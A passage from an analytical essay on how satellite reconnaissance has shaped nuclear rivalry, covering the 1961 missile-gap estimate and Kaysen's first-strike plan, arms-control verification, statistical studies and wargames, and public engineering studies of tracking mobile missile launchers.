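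Knowing the true number of Soviet missiles did not stop the American buildup. According to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023), the CIA was sure by 1964 that the Soviet Union had no more than 197 missiles able to reach the United States, which by then had more than 800 ICBMs. The military share of the American economy fell in those years, and the buildup might have been larger without satellite photographs. But programs that the missile gap had helped to start continued after the gap had vanished.

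### A short target list

In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev was threatening to end Western rights in Berlin, and the United States had only one plan for nuclear war. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, calculated from official figures that the plan would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, more than 100 million people, if the full force flew. He doubted that any president would order this after losing a battle on the road to Berlin, so he sketched a smaller first strike for that case.

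Kaysen's target list had 88 aim points. Of these, 46 were home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 were staging bases for bombers on their way to America, and 16 covered the ICBMs, with two for each of "at most 8 missile sites." He thought 41 bombers could hit the first targets within 15 minutes of one another if they came in low, in small numbers, from many directions. He allowed for a quarter of the bombers to drop out on the way, so the raid needed 55. He estimated 500,000 to a million Soviet deaths.

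His memorandum is dated 5 September, 16 days before the new estimate, but confidence in the old one was already falling. A day later Cabell (1961), in *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces*, told the president on the CIA's behalf that 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high." The low number mattered to the plan because, at eight launchers to a complex, the 150 that the CIA had once expected would have meant about 19 complexes, each able to fire on American cities if the bombers missed it.

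Yet Kaysen also noted that only four of the eight sites could be targeted at the time, and two weeks later the analysts claimed good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBMs were likely to be. That was enough to estimate the number of sites, but far too little to plan an attack on all of them. If a search of half the area turns up four sites, there are probably about eight in all, and certainly not dozens. But if eight sites are scattered at random and the photographs cover half the area, the chance that they show all eight is 1 in 256. The photographs of 1961 could therefore dispel the belief in a missile gap well before they could support a disarming strike. Missing a site could be disastrous, since Kaysen calculated that a few megatons on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people. The Soviet Union also had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of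 them within range of Europe.

Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to have questions about it sent to General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, on 19 September. The accompanying *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* lists as one alleged weakness of the existing plan that it did not allow a surprise first strike on military targets alone. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes the meeting the next day. Power did not believe the new, low estimate and wanted U-2 spy planes to fly over the Soviet Union again. He advised that if nuclear war became inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key targets. Kennedy asked how long Soviet missiles took to launch and was told five to ten minutes for a crew on full alert and up to three hours for one on routine standby. In October the Joint Chiefs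 of Staff tacitly rejected Kaysen's plan, leaving Kennedy with the existing plan for a massive strike.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the satellites. Kaysen's memorandum does not name them, and The American Prospect (1994) drew attention to a record of a meeting on 20 July 1961, two months before the estimate fell, at which Kennedy heard plans for a surprise attack. Ignorance had produced such proposals as well. Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, had urged presidents to consider striking before the Soviet Union grew too strong, at a time when the United States knew almost nothing about Soviet forces. Kaysen, by contrast, thought a strike might work because the Soviet Union was weak.

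Muszyński-Sulima argues that Corona ended serious talk of a preventive strike. That may be true of the later 1960s, but it does not fit the autumn of 1961. A draft for the president dated 28 October, *Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak* (1961), still assessed the advantages of launching the first major nuclear strike.

### Did the disclosure lead to Cuba?

The new estimate leaked to the columnist Joseph Alsop within four days. On 21 October 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech approved by Kennedy that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Soviet boasts. He gave no count of Soviet missiles, but he described American forces in detail and said that a Soviet attack would be suicidal. Khrushchev had dropped his Berlin deadline four days earlier, so the speech cannot have caused that retreat, though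 the leak might have played a part.

Seven months later Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba. Several things connect the decision to the lost bluff. The roughly 40 launchers he planned would have at least doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to reach the United States, at a fraction of the price of new ICBMs. In his memoirs he wrote that the missiles would protect Cuba and also even out the balance of power. Raymond Garthoff, who analyzed Soviet forces for the American government during the crisis and later wrote a history of it, thought the strategic balance was the main motive. Khrushchev had also received a report of an American first-strike plan early in 1962, which suggests that he was worried about the strategic balance.

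There is also good evidence on the other side. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. Sergo Mikoyan, whose father was Khrushchev's deputy, maintained that Moscow sent the missiles mainly to defend the island. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey. The CIA's reconstruction of the affair (1964) focused instead on why he believed until September 1962 that Washington would probably tolerate the missiles.

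Khrushchev had always known how few missiles he had, but now the Americans had learned it from satellite photographs and made it public. If they had kept it secret, he might have gone on bluffing for a while, though the American buildup would have exposed him sooner or later. The disclosure seems likely to have made him more willing to take risks, but it is much less likely that he would have kept his missiles out of Cuba without it.

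Satellites may have encouraged the Cuban missile crisis, but they also helped to contain it. Clouds blocked the view of the Corona satellite sent to photograph Cuba. But satellite pictures of Eastern Europe led Kennedy's advisers to conclude that the Soviet bloc was making no major preparations for war. Muszyński-Sulima, following the historian Ernest May, thinks this helped them stay calm.

### From tolerance to treaty

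Sputnik had crossed the United States without permission in 1957, which made it awkward for Moscow to claim that satellites needed consent to pass overhead. The Soviet government still objected to spying from orbit, and in 1962 it asked the United Nations to forbid it. It dropped the demand in 1963, by which time its own photographic satellites were working. American secrecy also made the satellites easier for Soviet leaders to ignore than a U-2 whose wreckage they had put on display. The Pentagon stopped identifying its reconnaissance launches in 1962, and no president officially confirmed that American satellites photographed other countries until Jimmy Carter did in 1978.

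In May 1972 the two powers made this practice law. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defenses, and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification" or impede them through deliberate concealment, though neither agreement uses the word "satellite."

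The agreements limited things that satellites could count. Silos take many months to dig, and missile submarines are built at known shipyards. So the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers, at 1,054 American and about 1,618 Soviet ICBM silos and pads, with separate ceilings for submarines. It did not limit missiles in storage or the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see. The ABM Treaty likewise limited large radars, which take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government insisted for six years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, then admitted the violation and agreed to tear it down.

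The two sides then competed by putting more warheads on each missile, which the agreement did not limit. The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, adding 1,100 warheads without building new silos. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried up to ten. This weakened crisis stability because one missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several missiles in their silos. The agreement left out multiple warheads partly because of verification, but also because neither side much wanted to limit them. In 1970 Washington proposed a ban on multiple warheads but insisted on on-site inspection, which it could expect Moscow to refuse. Moscow proposed a ban that would have let it catch up on testing.

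### Gaddis's argument

Many Cold War historians credit the satellites with more than arms control. In *The Long Peace* (1987), John Lewis Gaddis listed them among the reasons the two powers never fought each other directly. He described a "reconnaissance satellite regime" that developed without a formal agreement and that both sides came to value. In his account, it made a surprise attack on the scale of Pearl Harbor far harder to prepare unseen and spared each government from having to assume the worst about the other. President Lyndon Johnson made a similar point in 1967, saying that space photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the space program because "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has."

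The argument that satellites reduced fear is persuasive. American estimates of Soviet forces fluctuated much more before 1961 than afterward, and documents show that photographs changed officials' minds. It is harder to show that the satellites kept the peace. In the same decade, both sides acquired missiles that could survive an attack, and the crises in Berlin and Cuba had frightened their leaders. Any of these could also explain why the years after 1962 were calmer. Most of the evidence is also American, since Russia has released little about its own satellites.

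The papers of September 1961 leave little doubt that the same low count of missiles can relieve one official and give another the idea of attacking. But they cover a single case, so researchers need to compare many rivalries to learn which reaction is more common, and whether a weaker power with good satellites would have behaved like the stronger one.

### Off the map

The Soviet Union first responded to satellite reconnaissance by putting missiles in hardened silos. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963) judged that Moscow was not trying to match American numbers and would rely partly on hardened ICBMs and submarine missiles. A later State Department *National Intelligence Estimate* forecast that about a third of Soviet ICBMs would be in hard silos by mid-1965. By the late 1970s, however, warheads were accurate enough to threaten silos, and satellites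 had supplied the silos' coordinates.

The first American Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960, so the move of missiles to sea did not begin as a response to satellites. Satellites had more influence on the shift to road-mobile missiles. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20 from 1976 and an ICBM, the Topol, from 1985. Satellites were also delivering images faster. Corona's film had taken days to reach an analyst, but the American KH-11, first launched in December 1976, transmitted its pictures electronically. The promise not to interfere with satellites protected the KH-11 whether it was used to check treaty compliance or to find targets.

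Mobile launchers are harder to attack than fixed ones, but also harder to count. American planners tried to design a mobile force that Soviet satellites could still count. President Carter approved a plan in 1979 to shuttle 200 large MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, so that an attacker would have had to aim at every shelter. To prove that there was only one missile for every 23 shelters, crews would have periodically opened ports in the shelter roofs so that Soviet satellites could see inside, then closed the ports and moved the missile. The plan was enormously expensive and unpopular in both states, and President Reagan canceled it in 1981. But it shows that a state can sometimes reveal how many missiles it has while hiding where they are, if it designs the force to allow this. The START treaty of 1991 used a cheaper version, in which each side could ask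 the other to park its mobile launchers in the open for satellites to count.

### When anyone can buy the picture

Until the 1990s only a few governments had detailed satellite images. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers at the Middlebury Institute, announced that they had found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the deserts of northwestern China. They used images from Planet, an American company whose small satellites photograph most of the world's land every day. The holes were about three kilometers apart and covered by inflatable domes like those at a known Chinese training site. Within weeks other American analysts found two more fields, bringing the total to around 300 silos. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the holes were for wind turbines.

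The images gave the American military little it did not already have, but they changed the public argument. Outsiders could now check the Pentagon's claims about China's buildup, which they had previously had to take on trust. The images did not show whether the silos held missiles. Lewis raised the possibility that China meant to play the same shell game as the MX, with a few missiles moved among many silos, while others expected China to fill them all. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100. By then the silos had become a standard argument in Washington for a larger American arsenal, so the discovery probably did more to feed an arms race than to slow one.

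Governments can restrict these companies. American licenses allow Washington to limit what a firm collects or sells when national security is at stake, and a 1990s law limited the sharpness of American commercial images of Israel. In March 2025, as part of its pressure on Kyiv to negotiate, the United States cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images bought through a government program, then restored it within days. During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, Planet delayed its images of the Middle East by two weeks to keep them from helping attacks on American and allied forces. It later withheld them indefinitely at Washington's request.

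The two-week delay makes a picture too old for targeting aircraft, but a journalist can still use it to check which buildings a strike destroyed. The indefinite ban prevents both uses. American rules also do not bind foreign firms. Early in 2026 a Chinese company, MizarVision, was publishing satellite images of American bases in the Middle East on which software had labeled the aircraft.

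## Statistical studies and wargames

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) tests whether reconnaissance satellites usually calm rivals or embolden them. It compares pairs of states between 1950 and 2010, treating one state in each pair as the potential aggressor and the other as the potential target. It then examines how the likelihood of a militarized dispute with many casualties varied with which of the two owned reconnaissance satellites. A militarized dispute starts when one state explicitly threatens to use force against another, displays force against it or uses force on it (*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, 2023). Most such disputes kill nobody, so studying only the deadly ones leaves out the many border incidents and naval standoffs that never came close to war.

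Serious disputes were less likely if either state in the pair owned satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. The result was statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but even a small difference can be statistically significant.

Their explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks harder. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they compare satellites with human spies. A spy is useful only until the other side identifies them, so governments keep their spies' discoveries secret. A satellite remains useful even when everybody knows about it, because a state cannot easily hide an army from it and might start a war by attacking it. An aggressor therefore knows that its target will see the preparations. The target, less worried about surprise, has less reason to strike first.

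This accounts well for targets that own satellites, but less well for the finding that an aggressor's satellites also make serious disputes less likely. Early and Gartzke reply that everyone knows satellites would help their owner in a war, and that states usually make concessions when a rival has an obvious advantage they cannot easily undo. If so, some of the peace in Early and Gartzke's data came from weaker states giving in, and the rivals may have feared each other as much as ever. The reply also applies poorly to mobile missiles, because a government may not know that a rival has just located its launchers, and if it finds out, it can undo the advantage within the hour by moving or firing them.

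Some aggressors may have changed their methods. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke noted on the political science website Good Authority that Russia had used soldiers without insignia in Ukraine in 2014 to avoid the consequences of an open attack. A switch from invasion to infiltration can look like peace in a count of deadly disputes.

### Wealth, nuclear weapons and the end of the Cold War

Satellite owners tend to be rich and powerful, and this might explain the result instead of their satellites. Early and Gartzke controlled for national power, distance, alliances and ongoing rivalries, and the effect remained. Power is also an unlikely explanation because strong states usually get into more disputes than weak ones. The United States fought in Vietnam and Iraq while it had the world's best satellites, and China invaded Vietnam in 1979, four years after launching its first successful photographic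 satellite.

Nuclear weapons are harder to rule out. Until the mid-1990s the only states with military photographic satellites were the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China, and all three had nuclear weapons. For decades, then, the evidence about rivals that both had satellites came from only three pairs of states, and in each pair each side could destroy the other's cities. France, Israel, Japan and Germany launched satellites after the Cold War, but they were all friendly to the United States and mostly to each other. The data therefore include hardly any pairs of enemies in which both had satellites and neither had nuclear weapons.

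Time is a further problem, because no state had a satellite in 1950 and many had one by 2010. Any trend toward peace in those years, whatever caused it, would make satellites appear to reduce conflict. Scholars disagree about whether there was such a trend. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) points out that researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on the type of conflict they choose and what they measure.

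Studies of pairs of states can also mislead when wars involve more than two states. The best-known finding from such studies is that democracies do not fight one another. *Triangulating War* (2018) found that the statistical support for this vanished after accounting for the enemies that two democracies shared. Many satellite owners have shared enemies too, so Early and Gartzke's result might be sensitive to the same test. Another flaw probably makes the effect of owning satellites look smaller than it is, because the United States gives images to friendly governments, and some states counted as having no satellites could therefore still see what their neighbors were doing.

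For nuclear rivals, the most important limit of statistical studies is that an average can hide a few pairs whose risk has risen. Suppose that a hundred pairs of rivals each have a 2 percent chance of a serious dispute every year. Satellites cut the chance to 1 percent for 95 pairs but raise it to 8 percent for the five pairs whose hidden missiles they expose. The average falls to 1.35 percent, and a statistician would correctly report that satellites are associated with fewer disputes, although five pairs are now four times as likely to have one.

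### Ukraine in 2022

CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space* recounts that American and European satellite companies photographed Russian forces gathering along Ukraine's border before Russia invaded in February 2022. SpaceX had put a Ukrainian reconnaissance satellite into orbit that January, so both countries nominally owned one, and Early and Gartzke found the strongest effect when both sides did. Their January article had argued that an invasion without surprise would have to be so large that its size "could give Putin pause."

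After Russia invaded Ukraine, they responded to the objection that exposure had failed to deter it in an article for 360info, which publishes academics' writing for news outlets. They wrote that even a deterrent that generally works will sometimes fail, just as some thieves steal in front of security cameras. They added that exposure still hurt Russia. American and British warnings forced Russian commanders to adjust their plans, the photographs may have sped up the international response, and satellite images helped Ukrainian troops find the armored columns on the roads to Kyiv.

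One war cannot refute a claim about averages. But the harm that exposure did to Russia is evidence that satellites help a defender fight, which is different from preventing the war. The satellite photographs showed where Russia's tanks were but not what Putin meant to do with them, and many observers thought he was bluffing.

### Tests of offense-defense theory

Early and Gartzke think that satellites favor the defense, so their result lends some support to the theory that war is likelier when attack is easy. Direct tests of that theory have produced conflicting results. Van Evera supported it with case studies of ancient China and of Europe and the United States since 1789. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, examined Europe over a longer period and found nearly the opposite. Wars between 1648 and 1789 were frequent and often dragged on for years with few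 decisive battles, which suggests that defense was strong. Wars between 1815 and 1914 were less frequent, but they tended to be short and decisive, which suggests that offense was strong. Consistent with the theory, however, neighbors fight far more often than distant states do, and the major powers have been at peace with each other since the arrival of nuclear weapons, which Fearon counts as favoring defense.

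Much of the disagreement arises because scholars define the offense-defense balance differently. Fearon argued that Van Evera's result for Europe after 1815 depended almost entirely on including diplomacy in the balance, such as Britain's readiness to oppose an aggressor. A theory that includes diplomacy comes close to the claim that war is unlikely when states try to avoid it.

Fearon's own measure also has a weakness, because it relies on wars that took place. If governments attack only when they expect to win quickly, most wars will be short even when defense is strong. Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) makes the related point that in any war we observe, at least one side thought conditions were good enough to risk fighting. Nilsson's *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma* (2012) studied wars from 1817 to 1992 and did not find that they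 were shorter when offense had the advantage. If Nilsson is right, the length of a war is a poor guide to the balance.

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, counted wars and militarized disputes across the whole international system. Their results cast doubt on offense-defense theory, and other theories of international relations explained an important part of the record. A 2003 study by Karen Ruth Adams was more favorable. According to *Offense, Defense, and War*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of a book that includes the study, Adams found the theory reasonably reliable for great powers but not for lesser states.

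Nuclear weapons may explain part of this split. Adams treats deterrence as separate from offense and defense, because a missile that can destroy an invader's capital cannot hold a border. Counting such missiles as defense makes the decades after 1945 a period of strong defense. The great powers mostly avoided fighting each other in those decades, as one would expect if defense were strong, but there were still wars in Korea and Vietnam and between Iran and Iraq.

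Giving a whole era one rating also assumes that the balance was the same everywhere. Blagden objects that "easy" means little outside a particular place, since jungles, seas and borders change what a weapon can do. In Blagden's view, the balance determines whether a state that already has a reason to fight thinks it can win without unacceptable losses, but it does not cause wars. This seems the most sensible reading of the conflicting tests, and it suggests that better sensors would matter little between friendly states and a great deal between hostile ones. Early and Gartzke studied something easier to measure, since anyone can check whether a state owns a satellite, while scholars still argue over whether the tank favored offense or defense.

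### A wargame with a disarming weapon

No government in the historical data could switch off a rival's nuclear forces, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put players in that position. They ran the same wargame with 580 people in 115 teams, once online and otherwise at military colleges, universities and other sites in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second it invaded, and the players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first. No opponent responded to the teams' moves, so every team faced the same situation.

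The researchers randomly varied what each team knew. Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a way into the neighbor's nuclear command network that would probably cut off its ability to launch for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbor had the same access to their own network. Others learned both, or neither.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
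|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half as many | None given | None given |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | None given | None given |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 29 teams, so 21 and 11 percent represent roughly six and three teams. Although these numbers are small, if the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would have had it is well under 1 percent. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario is weaker evidence, since three or four teams in each group account for it and chance could easily produce that.

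The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans for disabling the neighbor's nuclear forces. Twenty of them relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes, and four used other means without it. Just over 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. The briefings had described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same hedged language, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability.

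Vulnerable teams did not show the pressure to fire first that theories of crisis stability predict. In the teams that had only the vulnerability, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their missiles would launch.

The teams' precautions were less reassuring, because several let lower-ranking commanders decide to launch or planned to automate retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command network, and planned to tell the neighbor about this order. The order makes a disarming attack less attractive, but a software fault mistaken for a cyberattack could then start a nuclear war.

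Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in a new capability is more dangerous than fear of one. They recommend making command networks more resilient so that a potential attacker is less sure of success. The advice would apply equally to hidden missiles, and it conflicts with the hope that rivals are always safer when they know more.

The designers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. They expected cyber operations to matter little, and could say so with more confidence if even a very strong exploit changed nothing. But the exploit did change players' behavior, and a less reliable one might have tempted fewer teams, so the exaggeration weakens the result. The players also knew that nobody would die. Only 16 percent claimed technical or policy expertise in nuclear matters, though the share in a real cabinet might be no higher.

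In a later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider examines how command networks are laid out. A highly centralized network is efficient, but it can tempt a rival to escalate deliberately, because a successful attack on one hub could disable much of the network. In a 2026 interview on the podcast *Horns of a Dilemma*, Schneider extended this concern to surveillance networks that militaries are tying more closely to AI.

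### Exercises on sensors in a crisis

The teams in the cyber game were eager to use their advantage, but people discussing sensors in a crisis can be much more cautious. *Key Takeaways from Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, summarizes On the Radar, a two-year project by CSIS and the University of California, Berkeley. In its eight tabletop exercises, more than 150 people, from young scholars to senior experts, talked through scripted crises. In one scenario, North Korea seized a South Korean island, took soldiers hostage and set up a position 20 kilometers south of the demilitarized zone, while American reinforcements were 30 days away. In the other, Chinese and Taiwanese naval forces came dangerously close to each other in the Taiwan Strait, and interference with satellites left the United States with a poor view of the area.

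Participants had to decide which new sensors to use. They worried most about sensors that would enter the rival's territory, and often gave the risk of provoking the rival more weight than the information they would gain. Hersman and colleagues warn that a government that forgoes sensors for this reason may miss the signs of an attack.

The project's framework, set out by CSIS, covers other risks besides a surveillance craft being mistaken for the start of an attack. A sensor that serves both conventional and nuclear missions may become a target in a conventional war. For example, an enemy might attack an American early-warning satellite to help its short-range conventional missiles get past missile defenses, and Washington could take this for the start of a nuclear strike. Leaders may also receive more information than they can use, or delay a decision while they wait for a conclusive report.

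AI could worsen some of these problems. Software that predicts a rival's next move gives leaders a reason to act first, and the prediction may be wrong, especially if the rival has fed the software false data. Leaders may also dismiss a correct warning because they cannot see how the software produced it. These are the researchers' judgments, and the exercises did not measure how often any of this would happen.

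The cautious participants in On the Radar and the bold players in Schneider and colleagues' game may both have judged how escalatory an action was by how visible it was. Many of the bold players called the exploit less escalatory because it was covert, while a drone over a rival's coast is easy to see. But visibility is a poor measure of danger. A government has more to fear from discovering intruders in its launch network than from finding a drone photographing a harbor, and it may discover the intruders at the worst moment of a crisis.

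The exercises had no comparison group, so they cannot show that a particular sensor caused a particular choice. They do show which risks the kind of people who advise American leaders think of, but they are less informative about how Chinese or North Korean leaders would react. Hersman and colleagues note that decision-makers looked for clear boundaries, such as international borders, and that these boundaries may reflect Western assumptions.

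Most games about AI have been smaller than the cyber game. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends that governments, think tanks and funders pay for experimental wargames on how AI affects people who make nuclear decisions. It cites a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Such an exercise can suggest what might go wrong, but showing that the AI caused it requires many teams to play the same crisis, with and without the AI.

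### The missing case

No government is publicly known to have learned in a crisis that its rival could find all of its hidden nuclear weapons. Early and Gartzke's data therefore contain no example of how a government behaves in that situation, and adjusting for wealth or alliances cannot make up for the gap. The vulnerable teams in the cyber game came closest, but their networks had been penetrated, not their missiles located. A government that doubts its missiles will obey a launch order has little to gain by giving one, while a government that learns a rival can see its launchers knows that they work now and may be destroyed within an hour. Teams facing that second threat might not show the same restraint.

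Researchers could test this with the same game by telling some teams that the rival knows how many mobile launchers they have, and others that the rival knows where each launcher is.

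## Engineering studies of finding mobile missile launchers

An attacker must do four things to destroy a rival's mobile missiles. Its sensors must detect an object on the ground. An analyst or a program must identify the object as a missile launcher and not a fuel tanker or an inflatable copy. The attacker must then track the launcher as it drives, parks and hides, and a weapon must arrive before the launcher moves out of reach. All this has to work for every launcher at about the same time, because the rival can retaliate with any that the attacker misses.

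### Hitting a launcher that has started to drive

The last step, hitting a launcher whose location is known, is the easiest to calculate. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin studied the DF-31, a truck-borne missile that can barely reach the continental United States. Li assumed that China had 20 of them and that the United States knew where each truck was when American submarines fired from 4,000 kilometers away. The warheads would take 14 minutes to arrive.

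At 40 kilometers an hour, a truck travels about 9 kilometers in that time. China then had an average of 0.17 kilometers of standard road per square kilometer, so a circle with that radius contained about 45 kilometers of road. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within about 2.9 kilometers, so it covers 5.75 kilometers of road, and eight warheads cover all 45. The number of warheads needed rises with the square of the truck's speed.

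| Truck's speed | Warheads per launcher, average road density | Warheads per launcher, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Destroying 20 launchers at 16 warheads each would take 320 warheads, about a fifth of the 1,632 of this type on American submarines at the time. Li concluded that mobility alone could not protect such a small force, and that its launchers had to stay hidden. But the result depends on the size of the force, since destroying 100 launchers this way would take 1,600 warheads, more than the 1,550 that New START later allowed the United States to deploy. An attacker with conventional missiles cannot use a barrage like this, because those missiles have such a small blast that they must hit the launcher itself.

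### The argument that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press argue that technology is weakening both hardening and concealment. According to their International Security brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Two warheads per silo would therefore have succeeded 17 percent of the time at best in 1985, and 99 percent of the time in 2017.

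In 1985 the second warhead was also less useful because the first explosion could destroy it or knock it off course. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains why Lieber and Press think this problem has gone. If accurate warheads never miss, the second is needed only when the first fails in flight, and then no explosion disturbs it. In Strategic Studies Quarterly, Lieber and Press added that accurate warheads could destroy their targets with almost no radioactive fallout, which might make such an attack easier for a leader to order.

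Accuracy doesn't help against a launcher that nobody can find, so the argument about mobile missiles depends on sensors. Lieber and Press point to better radar satellites, drones, unattended ground sensors, and computers that quickly process the data and pass it to commanders. They also mapped how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could watch. Ludvik notes that they acknowledge in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area.

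Lieber and Press (2017) use this argument in *The New Era of Counterforce* to explain why nuclear powers still engage in arms races and seek allies even though their weapons should make them safe. A force that can survive an attack today may not survive one in twenty years, so its owner never feels secure. They accept that rich countries can keep their forces safe at considerable cost, but expect poorer countries with rich rivals to struggle. They also doubt that further arms cuts are wise, because cuts would leave an attacker with fewer targets just as its sensors improve.

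The 1991 Gulf War is the most discouraging precedent for the attacker. American and allied aircraft made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that they destroyed a single launcher (Wu 2013, *Certainty of Uncertainty*). Lieber and Press reply that sensors have improved greatly since then. Wu, a Chinese scholar of his country's nuclear forces, does not find the precedent very reassuring for China either, because American intelligence agencies put far more peacetime effort into finding China's missiles than they did into finding Iraq's.

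### What satellites miss

Satellites with cameras cannot track a missile force by themselves. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud leave the ground visible to these satellites only about 30 percent of the time. Using hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that a satellite could have seen all four at once for less than 1 percent of 2021.

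Radar has neither limitation. In one mode it makes still images, and in another it detects moving vehicles by a slight change in the frequency of their echoes. Li examined how well the second mode would track a DF-31 and found three weaknesses. The study assumed a planned American system of 21 satellites at an altitude of about 1,000 kilometers.

Roadside objects can block a satellite's view of a truck. If a truck drives 3 meters from a row of buildings 10 meters high, a satellite on the far side of the buildings cannot see it until the satellite is 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the radar echo from the ground hides the truck's. Li put the chance of detection at less than one in four on such a road, and at almost zero on a road with trees on both sides.

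The radar also detects only movement toward or away from the satellite. A truck driving at 20 kilometers per hour, almost at right angles to the radar beam, disappears for 36 to 100 seconds, during which it can travel up to 560 meters. If this happens at a busy junction, the radar cannot distinguish the launcher from the other vehicles it detects afterward.

Finally, crews can weaken the echo by covering the truck with a flat-sided metal box that reflects the radar beam away from the satellite. A satellite has to be closer to detect a weaker echo, so each one covers less ground and the attacker needs more satellites.

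| Strength of the truck's echo (radar cross-section) | Maximum detection range | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 square meters (no cover) | 2,800 km | 21 |
| 2 square meters | 1,970 km | 50 |
| 0.2 square meters | 1,310 km | 200 |
| 0.01 square meters (theoretical best) | 1,033 km | 2,139 |

The most thorough public study of the problem is MacDonald's MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021). MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and simulated how often each would detect launchers. He also modeled how uncertainty about each launcher's position would affect an attacker's strike planning against two rivals, one as strong as the attacker and one weaker. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Several countermeasures were cheap or already available, so he judged it unlikely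 that radar satellites would make mobile missiles vulnerable.

The countermeasures are a stronger argument against the system than its cost. Spread over 20 years, $300 billion is $15 billion a year, which the United States could afford if it thought the system would work.

A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) explains how the attacker's uncertainty grows when launcher crews drive only between satellite passes. If a launcher can choose among three shelters in each gap between passes, it could be in any of up to 81 places after four gaps. The attacker can rule out only the roads that its sensors were watching. The launchers are unlikely to all be visible at once, so the attacker must track them for days or weeks before striking.

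CISAC's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), the summary of a talk at Stanford, reports MacDonald's later view that most scholars underestimate mobile missiles because they implicitly assume crews will operate them badly. He thinks simple operating practices are enough to protect the launchers today. His argument is persuasive if the attacker has only satellites. But drones, ground sensors or a spy in a missile brigade could fill some of the gaps in satellite coverage, and the crews have to follow these practices without a mistake for years.

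### Cheaper satellites and better software

The cost estimates are out of date. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and a similar sum to operate for 20 years. The system could have observed fairly fast vehicles only 40 to 67 percent of the time. Watching an area 75 percent of the time with images that show 1-meter details would have taken 88 satellites, and each additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

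Fetter and Sankaran describe how much cheaper satellites have become. Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle. It costs about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy and could cost $500 on Starship, the company's larger rocket. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. Governments are also buying small satellites in large numbers. In 2024 the US National Reconnaissance Office began launching a constellation that it expects to include hundreds of satellites.

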